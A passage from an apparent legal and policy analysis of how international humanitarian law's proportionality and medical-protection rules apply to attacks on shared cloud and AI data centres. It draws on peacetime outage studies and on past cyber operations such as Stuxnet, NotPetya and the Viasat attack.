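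No rule sets how many days a payment failure can last before it endangers health. That depends on whether people have cash or a second card, how much food and medicine they keep at home, and whether shops can restock without their software. The Moscow journalist who paid with another bank's card was inconvenienced, but a diabetic whose pharmacy can neither check prescriptions nor order insulin could be in danger within days.

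Earlier attacks also affect how much weight new damage carries. Gillard gives the example of a city that has already lost some of its water treatment plants, where further damage weighs more than if all the plants were intact. Ukraine's planners should therefore have expected the 11 October strike on Yandex's Vladimir site to do more harm than an identical strike before the Sasovo attack, because two of the sites that might have taken over Vladimir's work were already damaged.

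Moffett and Travers suggest in Opinio Juris that severe cases may also fall under the IHL rule against attacking or "render[ing] useless" objects indispensable to civilians' survival, such as food and water supplies. They argue that software now manages many of these objects. The rule could matter if a strike on a data centre would stop a city's desalination plants, although the strike would affect the water supply only indirectly.

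### How many steps to follow

When an AI outage causes a death, it usually does so indirectly. For example, a drone starts a fire, the servers fail, a hospital's records program can no longer reach its AI model, a doctor misses a note about an allergy, and the patient dies. Most lawyers now accept that an attacker must count some indirect harm of this kind.

Gillard sets no limit on the number of causal steps between an attack and the harm that must be weighed. She points out that the treaty requires the military advantage to be "direct" but does not require this of the harm. Under her test, harm counts if it would not happen but for the attack and a reasonable person in the attacker's position could have foreseen it. One of her examples is an attack on a power station that stops water purification and leads to an outbreak of disease. Distance, delay and extra steps matter only because they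 may make the harm less likely, in which case the attacker gives it less weight.

The US manual is narrower. As quoted in a Just Security essay, its rule generally covers "immediate or direct harms", and attackers need not consider "remote" ones. But under the manual, attackers must count patients who would die soon after an attack on a power plant because their hospital lost electricity. The essay recommends replacing this wording with a test that covers all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct or indirect. Denmark's manual already uses a test of foreseeability and causation. Gillard objects that people who exclude "remote" harm do not explain what the word means.

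Both approaches would cover a patient who dies within hours because staff cannot open a record. They could differ over a patient whose cancer goes undetected for months because the outage delayed a scan. Under Gillard's test, the attacker counts that harm and adjusts its weight for uncertainty, while an American planner could exclude it as too remote.

Gillard's one exception is harm that results from someone else's conduct and not from the physical effects of the attack, for example if the enemy executes prisoners in revenge. But if sanctions prevent a city from buying spare parts for a bombed water plant, the resulting disease counts because it stems from the physical damage. Harm from a doctor's mistake after a missile strike should count for the same reason.

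This test is hard to apply to a cyber operation that locks the servers without breaking anything, because the doctor's mistake cannot be connected to any physical effect. A literal reading of the exception would exclude the patient's death from the assessment. That can hardly be the intention, and the sensible solution is to treat the loss of the service as equivalent to a physical effect.

An attacker cannot discount civilian harm just because the defender put its military systems on the same servers as hospitals. Gillard says an attacker must count the deaths of involuntary human shields, even though the enemy put them in danger. A hospital that does not know it shares a server with an army is in a similar position to those shields.

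The attacker cannot simply assume that civilians will cope. Gillard says it may consider foreseeable repairs but should usually give them little weight, because war is unpredictable. She thinks it perverse to justify more harm by expecting aid agencies to relieve it. Failover that a hospital has already arranged is more dependable than a possible later repair. But the attacker in the imagined region does not know that 40 of the 60 hospitals have failover, so it has no basis for leaving them out of the expected harm.

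### What the attacker must find out

The test of what an attacker should foresee is objective. The Yugoslavia tribunal referred to a "reasonably well-informed person" making reasonable use of the available information. According to Gillard, an attacker must use the information it has and any it could reasonably be expected to obtain, from all sources. She expects more when a force plans an attack in advance than when a target appears suddenly. A data centre is a large, fixed building, so the attacker will nearly always have time to investigate.

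Pentagon lawyers took a similar position in 1999, when they discussed the coalition's attack on Baghdad's electricity system in the 1991 Gulf War. They wrote that a commander could not properly weigh the harm without making a "reasonable effort" to find out whether the system served civilian purposes essential to public health and safety. For cyber operations, the ICRC says the commander's sources of information should include technical experts.

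Harm to a hospital can be foreseeable even if the attacker did not know that the hospital used the service. Cloud providers keep their customers' identities secret, but a commercial data centre that serves a whole country will probably have hospitals, banks or public services among its tenants. An attacker can also check government contracts, customer announcements and reports of past outages.

Warring parties also have better information now about the effects of disabling a cloud service. Moffett and Travers mention a 2021 fire at a French data centre owned by OVHcloud that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. Iran might have argued in March 2026 that nobody had seen the effects of a military strike on a large cloud region, but Russia and Ukraine could not argue this in the autumn, after months of reports on banks and businesses in the Gulf.

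An attacker must use what it knows, even if that is more than it was required to find out. If its cyber unit has broken into the provider's network and seen the hospitals' accounts, its drone commanders cannot plan as though the building supported no civilian work. If a reasonable search leaves the number of hospitals uncertain, the attacker should estimate it, because under Gillard's test uncertain harm counts for less but still counts.

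### Mental harm

The treaty does not define injury, and Gillard finds that military manuals and courts have hardly discussed it. The argument for counting serious mental illness as injury is that it can disable a person as thoroughly as a wound, while the objection is that fear and distress are present in every war, so an attacker could not separate out the effect of one strike.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* excludes stress and fear from incidental harm, but in defining an attack it treats severe mental suffering as comparable to injury. The Mostar trial judgment gives some support for counting psychological harm, although it is impossible to tell whether the judges would have reached the same result without considering that harm.

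For an AI outage, the line would leave out the anxiety of people who cannot reach their bank and the strain on nurses who have to work from paper. It might include a patient whose severe psychiatric illness worsens because a clinic loses its records. The attacker would have to foresee this harm, but would probably know even less about a clinic's psychiatric patients than about a hospital's emergency department.

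### Civilians in other countries

Harm to users in other countries who lost Yandex's services counts in the proportionality assessment just as harm to Russians does. Gillard says that a civilian's nationality is irrelevant, that nobody appears to dispute this, and that harm far from the attack can still count. Even harm to the attacker's own nationals counts. A UN commission took this approach when it assessed a Syrian government air strike that damaged a water spring, considering civilians in both government and opposition territory.

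Disabling a shared service can harm civilians in countries that are not at war. A country without its own cloud region may keep its hospital records in a neighbour's, which puts the hospital's patients at risk if the neighbour goes to war. The American test of remoteness might be an obstacle to counting them, and an attacker may find it harder to learn about tenants abroad, but neither is a reason to exclude civilians because they are foreign.

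Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, describes neutral territory as inviolable except in unusual cases, such as when a neutral state fails to stop a warring party from operating there. This rule may not help users in a neutral country when a strike on a data centre elsewhere cuts them off, so the proportionality rule may be their main protection.

Wounded soldiers are a harder case than foreign civilians because the treaty refers only to civilians, and a hospital that loses its AI service may be treating both soldiers and civilians. According to Just Security, the US manual generally excludes wounded soldiers from the proportionality assessment but still requires feasible precautions to protect them. The ICRC includes them in the assessment, and states have not reached a consensus.

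### What counts under each reading

The narrowest reading in the table takes the whole-object view, requires physical damage, and excludes remote harm, mental harm, data and wounded soldiers. The broadest takes the ICRC view and counts lost functionality, data, serious mental illness, wounded soldiers and every foreseeable knock-on effect. Few states have taken a position on all these points. A "Yes" in the table means only that the attacker must weigh the loss if it is foreseeable.

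| Loss | Narrowest reading | Broadest reading |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian technician dies in the data centre | Yes | Yes |
| Fire spreads to a civilian building next door | Yes | Yes |
| Hospitals' servers burn inside the targeted building | No | Yes |
| A hospital's records program stops working | No | Yes |
| Patient records disappear and there is no backup | No | Yes |
| A patient dies within hours because staff cannot see a record | Yes | Yes |
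| A delayed scan leads to a late cancer diagnosis | Probably not | Yes |
| A wounded soldier dies because a hospital lost the service | No | Yes |
| Card payments fail for a day | No | The disabled payment system, but not the customers' inconvenience |
| An online shop loses a week's sales | No | No |
| People go hungry after weeks without payments or deliveries | Yes, unless too remote | Yes |
| Users feel anxious or frustrated | No | No |
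| A patient develops a severe mental illness | No | Yes |
| A patient dies in a neighbouring country that is not at war | Yes, unless too remote | Yes |

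## How an outage harms patients, emergency callers and supply chains

An attacker that has to weigh patients' deaths needs an estimate of how many to expect. Published accounts of the 2026 strikes on data centres include no count of patients harmed, so the useful numbers come from peacetime failures: criminals locked hospitals out of their computers, a security company sent out a faulty update, and a telephone company botched an upgrade. None involved the loss of a general-purpose AI model, so a planner can use them only as analogies.

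### From a failed system to an injured patient

When a hospital's systems stop, patients are harmed mainly because staff lack information or treatment starts late. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* gives an example of each: harmful drug reactions may become more common when doctors cannot open the electronic record, and a heart attack patient may be treated later if the ambulance has to drive to a more distant hospital.

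*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and searched more than 3,000 health forums on Reddit. It catalogued 316 harms, 132 from the studies and 184 from the forums. These totals count reported kinds of harm rather than patients, so they do not give a rate. The Reddit posts are unconfirmed, but they may include harms the journals miss, since some staff said they feared for their jobs if they reported problems.

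Two groups of patients stand out in the review. The first is people whose outcome depends on treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with a stroke, a cardiac arrest or serious injuries. The second is people who rely on digital systems for routine treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it, including many with diabetes or cancer.

During an outage, ward staff without the electronic record are unlikely to catch an allergy that was missed at admission. Intensive care units often leave dose calculations to computers, so staff have to do them by hand. After attacks disabled cloud-based chemotherapy software, clinicians had to reconstruct patients' doses from memory. One clinician on Reddit described a four-hour wait for troponin, a blood test for heart attacks.

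### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks users out of their systems until they pay. The best evidence that such an outage kills people comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks to hospitals' claims on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier version of the study (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

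The attacked hospitals were busier and less often rural than the rest, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. But nothing the researchers could observe consistently predicted when an attack would come. They therefore compared each attacked hospital, before and during its attack, with hospitals elsewhere in the same state. As an alternative comparison group, they used hospitals attacked more than five weeks later, as does the journal appendix by Neprash and colleagues.

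*The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, a 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post that reprints the published abstract, reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent. A change in who came to the hospital after the attack cannot explain that increase.

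The researchers had not taken this result for granted, because many economists think American hospitals overtreat patients. If so, a hospital that had to do less might not have harmed anyone.

Although the percentage is large, the number of deaths is fairly small. Straw and colleagues cite an estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, about one a month over the study period. If the estimate covers the same 163 hospitals, that is fewer than one death for every two hospitals attacked. Deaths among patients outside Medicare would add to the total.

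At the same rate, a complete computer failure at the 20 hospitals without failover in the imagined region would kill eight or nine older patients. A planner could start from that estimate, but losing only an AI service would probably do less harm in each hospital, and a war could make any outage worse.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among the patients those hospitals admitted. Straw and colleagues cite a study that seems to conflict with this. It found that, around one attacked hospital, the share of people who survived with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent.

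Both findings could be right, because the cardiac arrest study looked at the most urgent patients near a single attack, and probably had few cases, while the Medicare study averaged many kinds of patient over dozens of attacks. Crowding may kill a patient in cardiac arrest while hardly affecting one with a routine infection. Distance also matters, because the nearest hospital still working was four to seven times further from rural victims than from urban ones.

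*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack with a rise of about 7 points in the mortality index of affected English hospitals that year. WannaCry is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because the index covers a full year and the worst of the disruption lasted only days. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems.

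### One laboratory company, many hospitals

The 2024 attack on Synnovis is closer to the loss of a shared AI service, because criminals hit a supplier that many hospitals relied on. Synnovis analyses blood tests, mainly for south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists five NHS trusts, a community health provider and primary care services in six boroughs among those affected.

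Manx Radio reports that the attack delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and caused 2,000 outpatient appointments to be cancelled and more than 1,000 operations to be postponed. Local health officials later found that 170 patients had suffered harm, most of it "low harm", according to Cyber Daily.

One patient died, and King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust concluded after an investigation that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal (2025) describes this as the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack contributed to a death. The confirmation came about a year after the attack, so patient deaths from the autumn 2026 strikes might not be confirmed until late 2027.

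Officials could trace these harms because records show when a doctor ordered a blood test and when the result arrived. If an AI summary never appears, the patient's file may not show that it was missing. An investigator would have to work out what the summary would have contained and whether the doctor would have acted on it.

Even in better-documented cases, it is hard to prove that an outage caused a death. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over an Alabama hospital that lost its computers for eight days in 2019. The suit claimed that staff could not see a fetal heart monitor that would have warned them to perform a caesarean, and that the baby died nine months later as a result. The parties settled, so no court decided what caused the death. News outlets blamed a patient's death in 2020 on a longer ambulance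 journey after ransomware hit a hospital in Düsseldorf, but prosecutors later concluded they could not prove the delay had killed the patient.

Delays to cancer care are easier to count than their effects on survival, which take years to appear. *Ransomware*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, records that a 2021 attack on Ireland's health service stopped radiotherapy at five centres and disrupted the cancer treatment of 513 patients. Interrupting radiotherapy gives a tumour time to regrow.

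### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers, and the machines crashed. Staff had to repair each one by hand.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that disruption was detected at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data, or 34 percent. The team was already scanning hospitals' internet addresses from outside to detect ransomware, so they could see which systems stopped responding.

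The researchers then tried to work out what each failed service did. Of the 1,098 services, 239 directly concerned patients. These included portals for viewing records, scan viewers and fetal monitoring systems. Another 169 helped hospitals operate, including staff rota systems. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

After the CrowdStrike failure, about 58 percent of hospital services came back within six hours, and about 8 percent were out for more than 48 hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average recovery time at more than 24 days when a cyberattack forces a hospital onto its emergency procedures. One likely reason for the difference is that CrowdStrike's update left the hospitals' data intact, while ransomware encrypts it. A cyber operation that only locks the operators out of a cloud region might therefore be more like the CrowdStrike failure,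 while wiping or bombing the servers might be at least as bad as ransomware.

The scans show how many hospitals one supplier's mistake can disrupt on the same morning. This matters to an attacker who assumes that patients can go to a nearby hospital, because that hospital may be disrupted too. The scans did not measure injuries or show whether staff had found a way around the failure, and they missed internal systems that were not visible from the internet.

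### Emergency calls

For an emergency call to bring help, the caller's phone must reach a network, the network must pass the call to an operator, and the operator must send a crew, usually with the help of dispatch software. The best recent evidence on outages concerns the telephone network.

Calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, failed on 18 September 2025 when Optus, the country's second-largest telecoms company, upgraded a firewall. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports on an independent review commissioned by Optus. The review found that Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls were carried by another route, but emergency calls were not.

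The Optus outage lasted almost 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. James's *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls did not connect. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* says early reports linked the outage to four deaths. The review put the number at two.

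Two deaths among 455 failed calls is about one in 230. A planner should not treat this as a general rate, because some callers may have reached help on another phone and some may not have needed an ambulance. But it suggests that a short failure of emergency calling can kill people within hours. It is also much easier to link a death to a failed call than to a missing record.

The backup arrangement also failed. A phone that cannot use its own network should "camp on" to a competitor's network for emergency calls. According to TelSoc's *News and Events*, a digest from an Australian telecoms society, the review did not establish why so many calls failed to transfer. One plausible explanation is that the phones still detected a working Optus signal. If so, a complete network failure might have been safer than a partial one.

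Emergency calls failed in Australia again on 8 July 2026, when Telstra, the country's largest network, had an outage. Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage* reports that the outage affected more than 600 emergency calls. That is close to the Optus total, but some affected calls may eventually have connected. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026) reports that in September a Senate inquiry examined eight failures since 2018 and recommended that phone companies let customers roam onto each other's networks.

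Dispatch software and AI models are used after a call connects, so their failure should usually be less deadly than one that stops calls from connecting. An operator who can hear the caller can write down an address and radio a crew. The danger is greater if a centre relies on AI to answer or rank calls, because it may not have enough operators to take over. The CrowdStrike failure disrupted emergency services in several countries, but Tully and colleagues do not estimate how much it delayed ambulances.

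### Food, fuel and medicines

Shippers need computer systems to track what is in a warehouse, who ordered it and which lorry or vessel should carry it, and to take payment. If one of these systems stops, goods can sit undamaged a few kilometres from the people who need them.

In May 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and many filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. An attacker may therefore have to expect harm from an operator's precautionary shutdown and from panic buying, as well as from the failed computers.

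During the CrowdStrike failure, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some factories and ports closed briefly. During the Telstra outage, passenger trains in Victoria stopped or ran badly for more than a day, and up to 80,000 businesses had trouble with payment terminals. The Telstra figures come from The Nationals' *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a party press release about Telstra's evidence to the Senate. The release has a political purpose, but Telstra had little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

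These numbers measure disruption, not hunger or illness. Shops and fuel depots hold stocks, so an outage of a few hours rarely leaves anyone without food. The 2026 strikes on cloud regions in the Gulf and Russia interrupted payments and deliveries for longer, but reports from there describe lost services rather than people going without necessities.

Supply-chain outages most clearly injure people by interrupting access to medicines. People who posted on Reddit during attacks on health companies described going without migraine drugs, psychiatric medication and contraceptives because pharmacies could not process their prescriptions. One patient with asthma wrote that "breathing burns" after losing access to medication. Straw and colleagues also found a report that laboratory fridges had gone offline, affecting the supply of blood products. The time these patients can wait ranges from less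 than a day to a week. An attacker could estimate the risk better from a country's stocks of insulin or blood than from the number of pharmacies that use the cloud.

### What losing an AI model adds

Ransomware can take away a hospital's records, telephones, laboratory results and door locks all at once. A hospital that loses only an AI model still has its records, and a doctor can read the patient's file instead of a summary. The ransomware studies therefore probably overstate the harm of an AI outage inside any one hospital. They also do not separate the effect of losing one program from that of losing another, so nobody can use the 34 to 38 percent increase in deaths to calculate how many deaths a lost summary would cause.

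The harm depends on what the model does. If it drafts letters, an outage causes delays. If it checks prescriptions, an outage removes a safeguard, and patients are at risk unless a pharmacist knows to start checking again. If it sorts messages by urgency, a message about chest pain may sit unread among requests for repeat appointments.

A model that keeps running but gives degraded answers, as Claude did in 2025, could be worse than an outage, because staff may not know that they need to switch to paper forms.

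Before the 2026 strikes, the share of US doctors who said in American Medical Association surveys that they used some kind of AI in their work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. These figures include many tools besides general-purpose models, and a doctor who uses AI to translate a leaflet does not depend on it. A planner would need to know how many hospitals use a model for a step of treatment that staff no longer carry out themselves.

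Staff may also lose the skill they would need in an outage. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Polish researchers examined colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced an AI tool that points out polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Experienced doctors working without the tool found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

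The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain part of the drop. It also concerned an image-recognition tool, and the effect may differ for a model that summarises text. If the finding holds more widely, an outage does more harm the longer staff have relied on the tool, because going back to the old method would not restore the old standard of care.

Hospitals have fallback procedures, usually paper forms and telephones, but Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to use them. A hospital could also switch to another company's model, but that might not help if both models run in the same cloud region or if the hospital has connected only one of them to its records.

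The harm also depends on how long the outage lasts. ChatGPT was partly down for much of 10 June 2025, and staff can generally get through an outage that short by working harder. They cannot keep that up for months, which is how long some customers of the bombed cloud regions have waited.

Peacetime figures could understate the harm from a wartime outage. The Medicare study found no extra deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but those hospitals' own systems still worked. If an attacker disables a country's only cloud region, many hospitals lose the service at once, while power cuts and wounded people add to the strain. In the imagined region, the 40 hospitals with failover could take patients from the other 20 if they had enough beds, staff and electricity.

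### Extra protection for medical services

IHL protects medical services more strongly than other civilian objects, even against operations that do not count as attacks.

Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, lawyers at the ICRC, argue in *Twenty years on* (2020) that the duty to respect medical facilities forbids parties from harming them in any way, including by interfering with their work or preventing supplies from reaching them. Deliberately disrupting a medical unit's ability to communicate for medical purposes may also be unlawful, although armies are generally allowed to jam enemy communications.

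The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* extends legal protection to medical data, so a warring party may not delete or alter it. This data includes patients' treatment records, data that medical equipment needs to work properly, and data that tracks stocks of medical supplies. The rule avoids much of the argument over whether data is an "object", because a state that denies it is one could still break the law by wiping a hospital's patient files.

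Medical transport has similar protection. The Tallinn experts consider it unlawful to change a medical helicopter's satellite navigation data to send it the wrong way, even though this would not be an attack on the helicopter. Sending false locations to an ambulance's dispatch software would presumably be unlawful for the same reason.

Even if someone is using a medical unit to harm the enemy, the other side must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the unit ignores it.

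The protection for medical services applies less clearly to emergency call centres, because they handle police calls as well as medical ones. Additional Protocol I separately protects civil defence organisations, whose tasks include warning the public, rescue, firefighting and first aid. That protection may cover a call centre run by such an organisation, but it is harder to apply to a commercial network like Optus.

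### Whether the protection reaches a commercial cloud

A hospital's own server room is part of the hospital, but a commercial data centre that rents space to a hospital and hundreds of other customers is harder to classify.

The argument for extending the protection starts from the word "respect". If a party may not interfere with a hospital's work, it should not matter whether the interference happens inside the hospital or at the supplier that runs its records. The ICRC's commentary already treats blocking a hospital's supplies as interference, and a modern hospital depends on its data as well as on supplies such as oxygen. Gisel and colleagues also quote the Oxford Statement, in which legal experts say that parties must not disrupt the functioning of health-care facilities through cyber operations. The statement does not limit this rule to operations on the hospital's own machines.

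The argument against treating a shared data centre as a medical unit is that medical units must work exclusively for medical purposes, and a shared data centre does not. If one hospital account were enough to protect the whole building, an army could protect its targeting software from attack by using the same provider as a clinic. The Protocol forbids parties to use medical units to shield military objectives, so it would be strange if renting the same servers as a clinic could shield them.

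The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the protection attaches to the hospital's data and functions, not to the building. On that reading, an attacker that deliberately cuts off hospitals breaks the special rule, even if it does so through a cloud provider. An attacker that targets the army's computing and foresees that hospitals will also lose service must apply the rules on proportionality and precautions. The Oxford Statement supports this division because it separately requires parties to take feasible precautions against incidental harm to health care, which would make little sense if all such harm were already unlawful.

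Some cyber operations are difficult to classify. Suppose a cyber unit inside the provider's system can tell the hospitals' storage from the army's but erases everything because that is quicker. Its purpose is military, but it knowingly deletes medical data that it could have left alone. The ban on deleting medical data should apply, and the duty to choose the least harmful method probably also forbids the erasure. The argument against the erasure is weaker if the unit cannot tell the accounts apart.

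Other suppliers may qualify as medical units themselves. A company like Synnovis tests blood to diagnose patients, and the Protocol's definition of medical units covers diagnosis. To be protected as a civilian unit, it would need to belong to a warring party or have official authorisation. A data centre that stored only medical records would also have a reasonable claim to be a medical unit, because the definition includes medical depots and pharmaceutical stores.

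| System | Extra medical protection? |
|---|---|
| Server room inside a hospital | Yes |
| Laboratory company that tests patients' blood | Probably, with official authorisation |
| Data centre that hosts only medical records | Probably, though its status is untested |
| Patient records on a commercial cloud | The data, in the view of Gisel and colleagues, but not the building |
| Model that a hospital adapted to calculate doses | Arguable, as data that treatment depends on |
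| General model that hospitals and an army share | No, unless the aim is to disrupt the hospitals |

### Food, water and relief operations

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I protects objects that civilians need to survive, and it prohibits more than attacks on them. Gisel and colleagues therefore conclude that a cyber operation can violate the article without damaging anything.

The Tallinn experts did not think the internet as a whole could be an object indispensable to the survival of the civilian population. They accepted that particular computer systems could be, if water installations, food production, irrigation or electrical generators cannot function without them. A cloud service that controls a city's water pumps might therefore qualify, but one that runs a supermarket's loyalty scheme would not. An AI model that plans food deliveries would probably qualify only if the deliveries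 could not continue without it.

Article 54 may not cover a cloud outage that cuts off water, because it protects objects indispensable to civilians' survival only from acts "for the specific purpose of denying them for their sustenance value". An attacker that disables a cloud region to stop an army's intelligence work could say it did not intend to cut off anyone's water. Gisel and colleagues read the rule more broadly, to include operations that a party can expect to make such objects useless. Their reading protects civilians better but is hard to reconcile with the words "specific purpose". Even if the narrower reading is right, the water loss counts in the proportionality assessment once it threatens people's health.

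Relief operations have their own legal protection, which requires parties to respect relief workers and supplies and to allow and facilitate impartial aid. The Tallinn experts conclude that cyber operations may not unduly interfere with such aid, even if they are not attacks, and Gisel and colleagues extend this to the data that aid organisations need for their work. A cyber unit that deliberately wiped an agency's list of food recipients would break the rule. If a strike on an army's servers destroyed the same list by accident, the agency would face the same problem as hospitals in a shared data centre. The food might still arrive, but the agency's staff would have to work out again who needed it.

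## Earlier operations against shared networks and power grids

Since 1991, warring parties have repeatedly disabled power grids and networks that soldiers and civilians share. This conduct could be evidence of customary law, but only if states acted out of a belief that the law required or allowed it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments seldom admit to cyber operations, so they reveal little about the legal beliefs behind them. They have said more about air strikes on power grids, which are hard to hide.

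### Operations the United States called off

During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in spring 1999, the Pentagon considered breaking into Serbian computer networks to disrupt military operations and basic civilian services. In November, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had held back. Midway through the war, its lawyers had warned that misuse of computer attacks could expose American officials to war crimes charges. This is one of the few cases in which legal doubt is known to have contributed to restraint, although officials also gave practical reasons, such as the weapons being untested.

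Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American military and intelligence agencies planned to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and paralyse his government's finances. According to a 2009 New York Times report, the Bush administration never approved the plan. Officials feared that the damage would spread to banks across the Middle East and Europe, and perhaps to the United States.

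That fear was a matter of policy, and partly of self-interest. The law might have restrained the planners less, because many lawyers leave economic losses out of the proportionality assessment unless they lead to physical harm such as hunger. The same officials accepted smaller effects on other countries when they attacked Iraqi communications at the start of the war. According to the Times, that attack temporarily disrupted telephone service in neighbouring countries that shared Iraq's mobile and satellite systems. In the late 1990s, an American attack on a Serbian telecoms network had accidentally hampered Intelsat, an international satellite system, for several days.

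### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it damaged about 1,000 of them.

The program spread far beyond the plant. The security company Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60 percent of them in Iran. But the destructive part ran only where the program detected the equipment arrangement used at Natanz, and the program stopped spreading after a fixed date in 2012. Owners of infected computers elsewhere mainly had to remove the program.

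Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, said in 2012 that Stuxnet looked as though a team of Washington lawyers had overseen its design. That is plausible, because the limits on which machinery it would damage fit the ban on attacks whose effects the attacker cannot contain. Secrecy explains those limits equally well, since a program that broke machinery around the world would have attracted attention much sooner.

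Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it or explained its limits. Neither was openly at war with Iran at the time, so international humanitarian law may not have applied.

Stuxnet showed that an attacker can confine physical damage even when the program spreads. This would be harder with a shared AI service, because Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had distinctive machinery, while the servers that process a hospital's requests may be identical to those that process an army's.

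### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, attackers spread a data-wiping program, later known as NotPetya, through an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Almost any company doing business there could therefore be a victim. Ukrainian banks, government offices and Kyiv's main airport lost computer systems, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand.

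The program also reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million after disruption at ports around the world. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

According to a US indictment, Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. Heritage Valley had no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and nothing suggests that the attackers knew its hospitals would be affected.

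In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack and called it "reckless and indiscriminate". "Indiscriminate" is a term in international humanitarian law (IHL), but the statement did not cite IHL. American prosecutors relied on ordinary US criminal law when they charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. A senior Justice Department official accused Russia of causing unprecedented damage for "small tactical advantages" when announcing the charges, according to the Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2023).

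Russia denied responsibility. In *Twenty years on*, written before the charges, Gisel and colleagues describe the attribution of cyber operations against Ukraine from 2015 to 2017 as contested, so they find it unclear whether those operations were connected to the armed conflict and whether IHL applied. Schmitt notes that in UN talks in 2016 and 2017, Russia and China refused to acknowledge expressly that IHL applies to cyber operations, although both had accepted its core principles in this context in 2015.

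### Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that they were probably the main target.

The outage extended across Europe, and thousands of households in France and elsewhere lost their internet connections. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, but Enercon could no longer diagnose or reset faulty ones remotely.

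The Viasat attack is the closest precedent for an attack on a shared AI service, because soldiers and civilians in several countries rented the same commercial product. Viasat said the attack affected a consumer part of the network but not the government customers the company served directly. If so, the attackers may have disabled many modems that had no connection to the Ukrainian army.

On 10 May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network. The EU called the outages indiscriminate, but it accused Russia of defying the standards of responsible behaviour that UN members expect of one another, not of breaking the law of war's rules on attack. Russia denied involvement and so gave no legal defence.

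A Russian lawyer could have offered a fairly strong proportionality defence of the attack on Viasat's network. A network that carries an army's communications on the first day of an invasion is an obvious military objective, and most of the civilians affected lost only internet access. But Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems to distributors. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts treat lost functionality as damage if restoring it requires new physical parts, so an attacker who accepts their view would have to count the civilian modems that needed replacing.

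### Kyivstar

On 12 December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which has about 24 million subscribers. Customers lost service for days, and some cash machines and card terminals stopped working. The company needed about eight days to restore everything.

The most dangerous effect was on air-raid warnings. Officials reported that alert systems malfunctioned in more than 75 towns and villages around Kyiv, and police used loudspeakers to warn people. The city of Sumy also reported problems. Nobody has published evidence of a death caused by a missed alert. But the proportionality rule depends on the harm an attacker should expect, and an attacker that is also firing missiles at a country should expect people to die if they do not know to take shelter.

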